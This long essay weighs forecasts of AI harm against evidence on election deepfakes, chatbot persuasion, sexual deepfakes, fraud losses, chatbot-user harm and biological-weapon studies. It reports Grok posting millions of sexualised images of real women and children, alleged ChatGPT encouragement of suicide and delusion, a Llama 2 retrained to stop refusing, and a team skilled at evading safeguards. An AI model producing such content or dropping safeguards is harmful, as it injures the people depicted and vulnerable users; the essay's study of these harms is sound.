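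Incident counts also give a joke seen by fifty people the same weight as a fake seen by five million. Researchers who count something else can form a different impression. *France*, from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), drew on 482 news articles about France's 2024 elections and called AI "a significant force", citing attempts at foreign interference, parody and voter profiling. But the number of news articles partly reflects journalists' interest, and many articles may be about one clip.

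By May 2024 the Turing Institute had found signs of AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023, and no clear evidence of an effect on results, TechInformed reported. After the US election, the Institute's Sam Stockwell said that people should be reassured by the lack of evidence that AI had changed the course of any election, but that "there can be no complacency", according to Carter, a journalist who covered the Institute's final report of the year.

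### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-known deepfake of the American campaign was a phone call that thousands of New Hampshire voters received on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. A voice that sounded like Joe Biden's told Democrats to save their votes for November, although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

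Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had been working for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, was behind the call. Phillips's campaign said it had not known about it. Kramer had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording, and the magician said the job took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Kramer later claimed he did it to alert the country to the dangers of AI.

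The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, reacted quickly, declaring in February that AI-generated voices fall under its existing restrictions on artificial voices in automated calls. It later fined Kramer $6 million. State prosecutors brought felony charges against him, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

The call had no visible effect on the result. Biden won with well over half the vote, even though his name wasn't on the ballot because of a dispute over the primary calendar and supporters had to write it in. Some people may have stayed home because of the call, but nobody knows how many.

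Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call used one fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. They also doubt that many people would believe the president was calling them personally to ask them not to vote. The call does confirm the narrower warning that a person with almost no money could produce a convincing imitation of a president.

PolitiFact observed that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The $6 million fine, for a recording that cost $1 to make, may have deterred imitators. The call's result may have deterred them too, since it gave political consultants little reason to think the tactic would help win elections.

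### Slovakia and Taiwan

People who think a deepfake has decided an election usually cite Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio clip appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said the clip was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The timing made it harder to rebut, because Slovak law imposes silence on campaigners and the media just before a vote. Progressive Slovakia then lost to Smer, the party of the pro-Russian former prime minister Robert Fico.

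Exit polls wrongly put Progressive Slovakia ahead, which made Fico's win look like a sudden reversal. Exit polls question people who have just voted, so they would already have included any votes the clip changed. The gap between the polls and the result is therefore evidence of polling error, not of the clip's influence. Fico's party, Smer, won by about 23% to 18%. To account for that margin, the clip would have had to move roughly one voter in forty directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer within two days. A shift of that size isn't impossible, but no survey shows that it happened.

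Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024), question whether the clip swung the election. They point to Slovaks' low trust in institutions, to politicians who spread disinformation themselves, and to encrypted messaging apps, where researchers can see very little. The clip may have hurt Šimečka, but this hasn't been proven.

Taiwan's election in January 2024 is a better test of whether a capable state could use the tools. Deepfake videos promoted a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Microsoft traced the operation to China and described it as the first confirmed use of AI-generated material by a state to influence a foreign election. Carr and Köhler (2024) report in *AI-pocalypse Now?* that people quickly exposed the fakes and began debunking them. Tsai's party kept the presidency. Carr and Köhler concluded that AI disinformation had been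 less common and less effective than most people expected.

### Why so little happened

Sceptics such as Kapoor and Narayanan call distribution the key bottleneck for influence operations. AI lowers the cost of producing misinformation but not of getting anyone to see it, and most of the text campaigns exposed by OpenAI struggled to reach an audience. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that demand matters more than supply. In their view, people look for claims that suit what they already believe and don't much mind how well they are produced, so extra falsehoods compete for the attention of the same committed partisans and convert hardly anyone else.

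The two biggest falsehoods of the last weeks of the American campaign were a claim that immigrants were eating people's pets and one about the federal response to two hurricanes. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the spread of either. A false claim can spread without a forged video when a candidate repeats it on television.

If this explanation is right, the forecasts for 2024 were false alarms, and better image generators will not make similar forecasts come true. But Kapoor and Narayanan think it applies best to polarised, close races in which the main parties are equally good at reaching voters, because the demand for misinformation there is already saturated. It is less clear what would happen in a local election with no news coverage.

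*Generative Propaganda* (2025) found instead that influencers, political consultants and other creators mostly made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because hidden attacks carried legal and reputational risks. If so, many of them could have deceived people but chose not to, which is closer to deterrence. But campaigners faced libel suits and angry voters long before anyone warned about AI, so this deterrence does not necessarily make the case a "possibly averted harm", which requires a precaution taken after the warning.

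New laws against election deepfakes may have restrained American campaigns, though they could have done little to restrain a Chinese or Russian agency. Texas had such a law as early as 2019. KEYT reported that it makes publishing a deepfake video within 30 days of an election a crime, with up to a year in jail, if the video is meant to deceive people and hurt a candidate. Comparing states that had a law in 2024 with states that didn't would be the natural way to test whether these laws had an effect, but databases with a few dozen American cases are too small for that.

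Platforms and AI companies also took precautions, and there is some data on the attempts they blocked. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused an estimated 250,000 requests for images of the candidates and President Biden in the month before the American election. That figure probably overstates the harm averted, because many of the requests were presumably jokes and a refused user could turn to another image generator with looser rules. The abundance of cheap fakes also makes it harder to credit AI safeguards with holding back a flood of deception, since people who wanted to deceive could use ordinary video editing, and many did.

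Journalists and officials were looking for deepfakes in January 2024, which must have helped them expose the New Hampshire and Taiwanese fakes so quickly. The warnings deserve some credit for that. But nothing in the New Hampshire result suggests that the fakes would have changed many votes if they had circulated for another week.

The last possibility is that the warnings were premature because the tools were still too crude. This fits video better than audio. By January 2024 a magician could fake the president's voice for a dollar, so anyone who wanted to use cloned voices against candidates did not need a better model. Convincing video came later. The Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) surveyed elections in 2025 and described more sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk, along with attempts to lower turnout and financial scams that used the election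 to lure victims.

Distribution and demand explain the most, because they account for both the cheap fakes and the scarcity of deepfakes. "False alarm" is the best label for the claim that AI would flood or overturn the 2024 elections, though nobody could have detected a fake that moved a fraction of a percent of voters, which would be enough to change the result of a very close race.

### Damage to trust

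Some researchers reply that the harm lies in people no longer knowing what to believe, rather than in changed votes. The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) reported that audiences in the British election were confused about whether content was authentic, and warned that online harassment could discourage people from standing for office. Kapoor and Narayanan, though sceptical about persuasion, accept that AI lets powerful people dismiss embarrassing recordings as fake, an effect usually called the liar's dividend.

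In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd at one of her rallies. Thousands of people had attended, and photographs and videos from many sources showed them. The claim may still have persuaded supporters who preferred to believe it, and Trump did not need AI to make it.

Experimental evidence on the liar's dividend is mixed. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, showed Americans reports of real political scandals, followed in some cases by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. This false claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had watched a video of it. Viewers still treated video as good evidence, though the experiments predate the current generation of video tools.

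Opinion has become gloomier since then. In a Marist survey of March 2026, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. By September, experts were telling Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that voters might begin to doubt real content as well as believe fake content. But expecting misinformation to spread isn't the same as losing trust, and trust in the media and in politicians had been falling for decades before voice cloning was possible. The warnings themselves may also have caused some of the anxiety, much as publicity about GPT-2 seems to have prompted some of the talk about misusing it. The claim about trust will remain unresolved unless someone separates AI's effect from the other reasons people disbelieve the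 news.

### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a fair test of the "crude tools" explanation, because the video generators were much better and campaigns used them openly. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track election advertising, had found 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads with about $20 million of spending behind them. By 4 September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million behind them (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). In *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, Greenwood (2026) reported 220 ads and $137 million by mid-October.

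Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The ratio implies that researchers found at most about $62,000 of such spending for the 2024 cycle. Some of the growth must come from better detection, but surely not most of it.

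The Wesleyan Media Project found the ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having its staff watch for AI visuals. It calls its figures an undercount, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI use, and 69% of the ads it had found by September carried no disclaimer. The figures also include many ads too fanciful to be called deepfakes. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, appearing as Batman, and Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor of California, as a gladiator in a packed arena.

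The ads about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, were nearer to what people had feared. In March the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans released a video of almost a minute and a half in which an AI-generated Talarico read out his old social media posts, as the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) reported. The posts were real, but PolitiFact noted that Talarico had never made the recordings. This sort of ad is hard to count as either deceptive or honest, because it uses genuine words in a fabricated performance. The video appeared many months before the 30-day period in which the Texas law applies.

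In May 2026, strategists and other experts thought the new ads seemed effective, according to The Express Tribune (2026), which also cited a study in which deepfake videos affected people's opinions. The election results gave this view little support. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won. Republican groups had paid for the great majority of the AI ads, but Hilton lost and the party suffered what Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, calls bruising losses up and down the ballot.

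This is weaker evidence than it looks. A party can lose because of the economy or an unpopular president even if its ads work, and without the AI ads it might have lost by more, or by less if voters disliked being shown fakes. Only an experiment comparing voters who see an ad with similar voters who don't could separate these possibilities. Still, this was the best opportunity so far for a technology that was supposed to overturn elections, with nearly $200 million behind it, and there was no clear sign of a large effect.

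The tsunami Etzioni forecast, understood as a large volume of synthetic political material, came about two years late, with the midterms. Most of it was advertising from identifiable sponsors, not anonymous forgeries. The evidence still does not support the expectation that such material would decide elections.

Incident counts since 2024 are also weak evidence about whether precautions prevented harm that year. By 2026 Meta and X had replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users, The Express Tribune reported. If fact-checkers alone had prevented a deepfake disaster in 2024, the 2026 elections should have gone noticeably worse. But legal protection had grown in the meantime, with at least 29 states restricting AI in campaign ads.

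### Chatbots as persuaders and as election guides

Altman's worry in 2023 had been about conversation. Unlike a video, a chatbot can ask voters what their objections are and answer them. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested such conversations on more than 2,000 Americans before the 2024 election. Each participant talked with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger shift was roughly four times what earlier studies had found for ordinary political ads. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by around ten points.

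*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a bigger British study, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people discussed some 700 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to pack its replies with information, increased persuasion more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

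These experiments were randomized, so they are good evidence that a chatbot *can* shift political opinions, but they are poor evidence of what a campaign could achieve with one. They measured shifts of a few points on a scale, which may not change how someone votes. The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid for their time, whereas most people hang up on campaign callers. A campaign would still have the distribution problem of finding people willing to listen to its chatbot.

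Campaigns intend to try using AI to persuade voters. A Republican operative said in April 2026 that AI agents that phone voters and argue for the party's candidates were on the horizon, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). The rules the Federal Communications Commission applied after the New Hampshire call are an obstacle, since a caller generally needs a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with an artificial voice. Altman's warning remains unresolved because experiments support it, but so far there is no documented case of it in an election.

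Many voters now consult chatbots without a campaign having to reach them. In a 2026 Pew survey, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and 42% of those users said they searched for information with them (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on the practicalities of voting. In October, 14% of their answers were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

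Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

Most forecasts for 2024 were about people deliberately deceiving voters, but nobody intended the chatbots' wrong answers in these cases. Kapoor and Narayanan had partly anticipated the problem, noting in 2024 that chatbots often got election questions wrong and that users relied on them too much. The wrong answers could turn out to be a harm that most forecasts missed, but that would require documented victims. The testers did not follow voters, so their results can't show how many people, if any, missed a deadline or went to the wrong polling place because of a chatbot's answer.

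## Victim figures and complaints: sexual deepfakes, fraud and harm to chatbot users

Sexual deepfakes and fraud harm people one at a time, so most of the evidence comes from surveys of victims, complaints to the police and lawsuits. Unlike an election deepfake, which has to reach a large audience to do what people feared in 2024, a sexual deepfake can hurt someone when only a few classmates have seen it, and a fraudulent phone call can work on a single listener.

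### Early warnings about sexual deepfakes

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who went by that name and in November 2017 opened a forum for putting the faces of female celebrities into sex videos. Reddit removed the forum in February 2018. That month the American law professors Chesney and Citron wrote in *Deepfakes* (2018) that stalkers were sure to torment victims with fake sex videos. But they called these videos "just the tip of the iceberg" and turned to what they saw as the larger dangers to elections, public order and national security.

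In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) predicted that most victims of fake sex videos would be female, and described the humiliation, fear and lost job offers that could follow. They took sexual deepfakes the most seriously but still gave more space to politics, with about five pages on harms to individuals and organisations and about ten on harms to society. Page counts are a crude measure, though, and Citron had already written a book about online abuse.

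*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), one of the first industry counts, found 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as in December 2018, and 96% of them were pornographic. On the five pornographic sites whose subjects the researchers analysed, all the people depicted were women, and 99% of them worked in entertainment. The researchers worked for Deeptrace, a company that developed deepfake detection, so they had a commercial reason to warn about deepfakes. But they noted that much of the media attention was on democracy and cyberattacks.

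Ajder and colleagues also described DeepNude, an app that could turn a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. It went online on 23 June 2019. Four days later, a critical article brought so much traffic that the site crashed, and the app's creators withdrew it, saying that the world was not ready for it. By then people had copies that, like published model weights, nobody could recall. Some people repackaged the software, and two new services offered an allegedly improved version for as little as $1 a photo.

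Ajder and colleagues predicted that the software would keep spreading and become easy to get and hard to counter. They named the tool, the harm and the people it would hurt, but gave no date or number of victims.

### Victims and "nudify" apps

The best victim figure is for children. According to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. The researchers ran household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country and scaled up the results using population data.

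In some of the countries, 1 child in 25 reported such a deepfake. That is about 40 children in a sample of 1,000, so the national estimate could be off by about a percentage point in either direction by chance. The surveys also miss children who never found out about a fake or didn't want to tell an interviewer. The total could be quite inaccurate and still support the conclusion that this happens to a great many children.

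Official reports of AI-facilitated child abuse in America grew from 4,700 in 2023 to over 67,000 in 2024, according to Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026). Neither figure covers adults. The fourteenfold rise is more than one would expect from better tools alone, and is probably partly due to companies and police looking harder.

"Nudify" apps, the successors of DeepNude, reached the main app stores even though Apple and Google ban them. In January 2026 Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could easily make sexualised images of women without their consent. Together the apps had 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million. In April the group searched the stores for words such as "undress". About 40% of the apps that came up could show women nude or scantily clad, and the stores' autocomplete sometimes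 suggested searches that led to more such apps.

The April release gives a lower total of 483 million downloads, but the two investigations selected different apps. Lifetime downloads only go up, so the lower total can't mean that interest fell. Downloads also don't measure the number of victims, since one person may download several apps and another may use an app only for harmless pictures. The figures show how easily people can get the tools, but UNICEF's survey is much better evidence of what people do with them.

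### Grok in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has its own account on X, the social network xAI owns. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to edit photos of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly.

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. To estimate how many were sexualised, the three *New York Times* journalists ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find images containing women and one to classify images as sexual or not. They then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively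 estimated that 41% of the images posted, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That proportion implies about three million sexualised images among the 4.6 million posted in that period. The Center's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children.

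The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, the sampling error is about 20% either way, which puts the total between about 19,000 and 28,000. Sampling error hardly affects the overall figure of three million, which depends much more on what counts as sexualised, and the Center's definition included anyone in swimwear.

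Other researchers got similar results. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* found that 53% of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That comes to about 160,000 a day, fairly close to the 200,000 implied by the newspaper's estimate.

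These totals are not victim counts, because users could target the same woman many times and some people, like Musk, were happy to appear in a bikini. The Center did not examine the prompts or original photos or try to establish consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. But even if only one image in ten showed a real person who had not agreed to it, that would be at least 180,000 images in nine days. At its peak in 2023, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people.

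Grok's marginal risk is harder to establish, because hundreds of millions of people could already have used a nudify app in private, and nobody counts what those apps produce. Grok did add distribution, which had been the main obstacle for election deepfakes. It published each picture on a large social network, often where the woman's own followers would see it.

X's safeguards also reduced the number of images, which dropped sharply after it limited Grok's image-making on the network to paying users on 8 January. A week later X said it would stop anyone from using Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards, and that its separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private. Since X could reduce the number of images so sharply within days, it could presumably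 have prevented many of them.

The forecast by Ajder and colleagues counts as a fulfilled warning. In the wider debate about deepfakes, sexual deepfakes are better classed as a "missed harm", since the prominent warnings were mostly about elections and national security. The evidence was available, as 96% of the deepfakes in the 2019 count were pornographic.

### A forecast of fraud losses

In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises banks, opened its forecast of American fraud losses with this case. It predicted that generative AI "could enable" losses to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Tech Brew's *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts* (2024) reported the forecast that June.

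Deloitte's staff scored each of the 26 types of fraud tracked by the FBI on how much generative AI might increase it, then assumed growth rates for three scenarios. The forecast is therefore based on professional judgement, not observed AI crime. In the conservative scenario, losses would reach only about $22 billion, according to Biometric Update.

Each year, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes the losses that victims report. The table compares the totals in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) with Deloitte's forecast of 32% annual growth.

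| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change from the year before | Deloitte's forecast at 32% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% | – |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% | – |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% | $12.3 billion (starting point) |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% | $16.2 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% | $21.4 billion |

The forecast appears to fit reported losses very well, but that is very weak evidence that AI caused the increase. Reported losses had grown faster before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 than they have since, so someone who had never heard of generative AI could have made much the same forecast by assuming that the earlier growth would slow down. (Deloitte's rounded numbers don't quite agree with each other. Growth of exactly 32% a year would give $37 billion in 2027, and losses would have to grow by 38% a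 year from 2025 to reach $40 billion.)

Deloitte singled out business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a manager or supplier to get a company to transfer money. Language models ought to be good at this, and this part of the forecast is easier to tell apart from the general trend. In Deloitte's aggressive scenario, losses from AI-assisted email fraud would reach $11.5 billion by 2027. Total losses to business email compromise, with or without AI, were $2.7 billion in 2022 and $3.0 billion in 2025, so they would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach that figure.

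### Why AI's share of fraud is hard to measure

In 2025, the first year the FBI labelled complaints as AI-related, it counted 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this, business email compromise for $30 million, and "distress" scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, for a little over $5 million. Voice cloning is good enough to enable more fraud than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which listeners mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers 80% of the time.

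The true figures could be much higher, because victims usually can't tell that a chatbot wrote the messages. Victims lost over $8 billion to investment scams in total, and the FBI argues that the gap between this total and the losses reported as AI-related shows that many didn't realise how much AI was involved. But there would be the same gap if most scammers didn't use AI. The figures may also include scams that didn't use AI, such as a fake investment fund that merely advertised an AI trading program.

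Even if every scam that used AI were correctly labeled, we could not tell from the labels how much AI added to the losses. Suppose people in one city lose $10 million to investment scams this year. Scammers then start using chatbots, and next year people lose $12 million, including $7.2 million to scammers who used AI. The $7.2 million would be labeled as AI-related, although total losses rose by only $2 million.

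- If losses would otherwise have stayed at $10 million, AI added $2 million.
- If a cryptocurrency boom would have pushed them to $11.5 million anyway, AI added $0.5 million.
- If stricter bank checks would have cut them to $9 million, AI added $3 million.

If one in ten victims of an AI-assisted scam noticed the AI and mentioned it, the complaint data would show $0.72 million. That figure would be too high in the second case and too low in the other two, and no one could tell from the complaints which case applied.

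The size of losses doesn't settle the matter either. The average loss in AI-related investment complaints was about $145,000, against $118,500 for all investment complaints. This might mean that AI makes scams more lucrative, or that people who lose more money write more detailed complaints, which are more likely to mention AI. In romance scams, the average loss was lower in AI-related complaints, at about $30,000 against $40,000 overall.

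Criminals certainly use the technology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users, though Anthropic says it chose its cases for being notable, not typical. The basic prediction that AI would help fraudsters has come true. Deloitte's forecast is unresolved until the figures for 2027 are in, and even a total of exactly $40 billion would not show how much of it was due to AI. OpenAI's 2019 warning about phishing is also unresolved. The FBI labelled only 803 of 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints as AI-related, but few people can recognise a machine-written email.

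### Harm to chatbot users

Fraud and sexual deepfakes require an offender, but a chatbot might also harm its own user without one. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, as reported in Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

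A complaint is one side's account, and lawyers choose the most damaging parts of a conversation. In a suicide case, a court also has to ask whether the person would have died without the chatbot, just as it is unclear how much fraud would have happened without AI. The suits by nine states against one company are a sign of how seriously officials take the matter, but they don't establish that ChatGPT caused the harms.

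OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect reliably.

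These figures describe the users' condition and don't measure the chatbot's effect on them. Any product with 800 million users has many suicidal people among them, and some of them may have received good advice. Still, if the model responded badly to only 1% of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people in a single week. To find out whether chatbots make such people better or worse off, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use a chatbot.

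*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind, warned of harm to chatbot users. Its list of 21 risks included people relying too much on a chatbot, or using it unsafely, because it seems human, and chatbots giving bad advice on subjects such as medicine. The paper cited a test in which a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 encouraged an imaginary patient to commit suicide.

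So experts had foreseen the harm, but only as one of 21 listed risks, which gave readers little idea which to prepare for. The warnings that reached legislators and newspapers in the next few years were more often about elections and weapons. Like OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2, they concerned malicious users rather than vulnerable ones, such as a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night. "Missed harm" is the best label here too, but only provisionally, since it is still unclear how often chatbots have contributed to an injury or death.

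### Many small harms and warnings of catastrophe

The $893 million in AI-related losses would not count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53, because the losses were reported in 22,364 separate complaints. Someone might reasonably object that the total loss is the same either way, and that a million abused children are harmed just as much when the offenders act separately.

The objection is right about how much these harms matter, but they don't make a warning of catastrophe come true. A person who said that a chatbot would help terrorists start an epidemic made a claim about what the chatbot could teach and what terrorists could do with it, and fake nudes are not evidence for either. If enough smaller harms could vindicate such a warning, it would almost always count as correct, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will always hurt some of them. Warnings of a "wave"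 or "tsunami" are about the number of victims, so each victim does count as evidence for them.

Small harms also give people a chance to correct mistakes. X tightened Grok's rules after about a week of public anger, which was too late to help the women in the pictures but could still protect others. A single catastrophe may offer no such chance, which is a good reason to take precautions before there are any victims. But a model can still be harmful even if no catastrophe has followed its release.

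## Controlled tests: chatbots and biological weapons

A biological attack could cause mass harm in a single event, because an infectious disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed to it. There are no victim figures to test warnings about AI and biological weapons against. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody had reported a case of biological misuse involving AI, so researchers could not assess the threat directly. Researchers have instead run experiments comparing people who have a chatbot with people who have only the internet. The participants write plans, answer test questions or do harmless laboratory work.

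### The alarms of 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students with no scientific training tested whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens and given advice on obtaining them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-capable pathogens widely accessible "as soon as they are credibly identified", even to people with little laboratory experience. The warning therefore depended partly on someone first establishing which pathogens could cause a pandemic.

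In October 2023, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues reported in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* on a hackathon with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Participants typed openly malicious requests into two versions of the model, one of them retrained to stop refusing. They concluded that releasing the weights of "future, more capable" models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however good the original safeguards were. This forecast is about Llama 2's successors and gives no date by which it should come true.

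Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that existing models could fill in some of the harder steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Anthropic had spent six months studying the problem with biosecurity experts. Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that, without suitable guardrails, the models expected in two to three years would fill in all the missing pieces, which could greatly widen the range of people with the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

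Amodei's forecast, for July 2025 to July 2026, was about AI progress and what it would enable people to do. He did not predict an attack. But the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a starker spoken version. It also describes a "substantial risk", but it leaves out the guardrails and refers to AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". Amodei offered senators private briefings on Anthropic's findings and published few details. That is understandable given the subject, but outsiders had to take the findings on trust.

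### The comparison with a search engine

None of this early work showed that chatbots gave people more help than a search engine would have. The MIT exercise had no comparison group working without a chatbot. The hackathon compared two versions of one model, so it could test the effect of safeguards but not whether the model helped more than the internet alone. Amodei said that some of the necessary knowledge "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks", but he gave no results from people who had tried to find it there.

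In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (June 2023), Sandbrink called it "an open question" whether the chatbots of the time taught dangerous biology better than search engines did. Sandbrink explained that they might, because a chatbot can combine many sources, adjust its explanation to a beginner, and bring up things the beginner did not know to ask about.

At the end of 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that it did not support the popular concerns. They called the comparison with the internet a "critical baseline" and noted that information is only an early step, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Several of them worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which had an interest in light regulation, but they were right about the missing baseline.

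### Written plans: RAND and OpenAI

By then two studies had made the comparison. In January 2024 the research institute RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which describes an exercise where twelve teams of three people played attackers. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one of the three teams had only the internet, and the other two each had a different chatbot as well. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan.

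Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9. Mouton and colleagues multiplied each plan's biology score by its operational score and took the square root. A plan that scored 1 for biology and 9 for operations would get 3 rather than the average of 5, because even excellent logistics can't make up for unworkable biology.

The plans averaged 3.52 without a chatbot and 3.30 with one. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in about 64% of such experiments. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

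Three extra teams, all with chatbots, gave the clearest sign of what did affect a plan's score. Two of them knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last out of fifteen. The third was skilled at getting past safeguards and scored highest, although its plan did not go through the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores. Its chat logs showed that the team got its biology mainly from diligent reading of published research. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up probably mattered more than access to a chatbot.

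Twelve teams are too few to detect any but a very large effect, and the chatbots' refusals may have hidden a smaller one. One of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The exercise is therefore decent evidence about the public chatbots of summer 2023, but weak evidence about the same models without safeguards.

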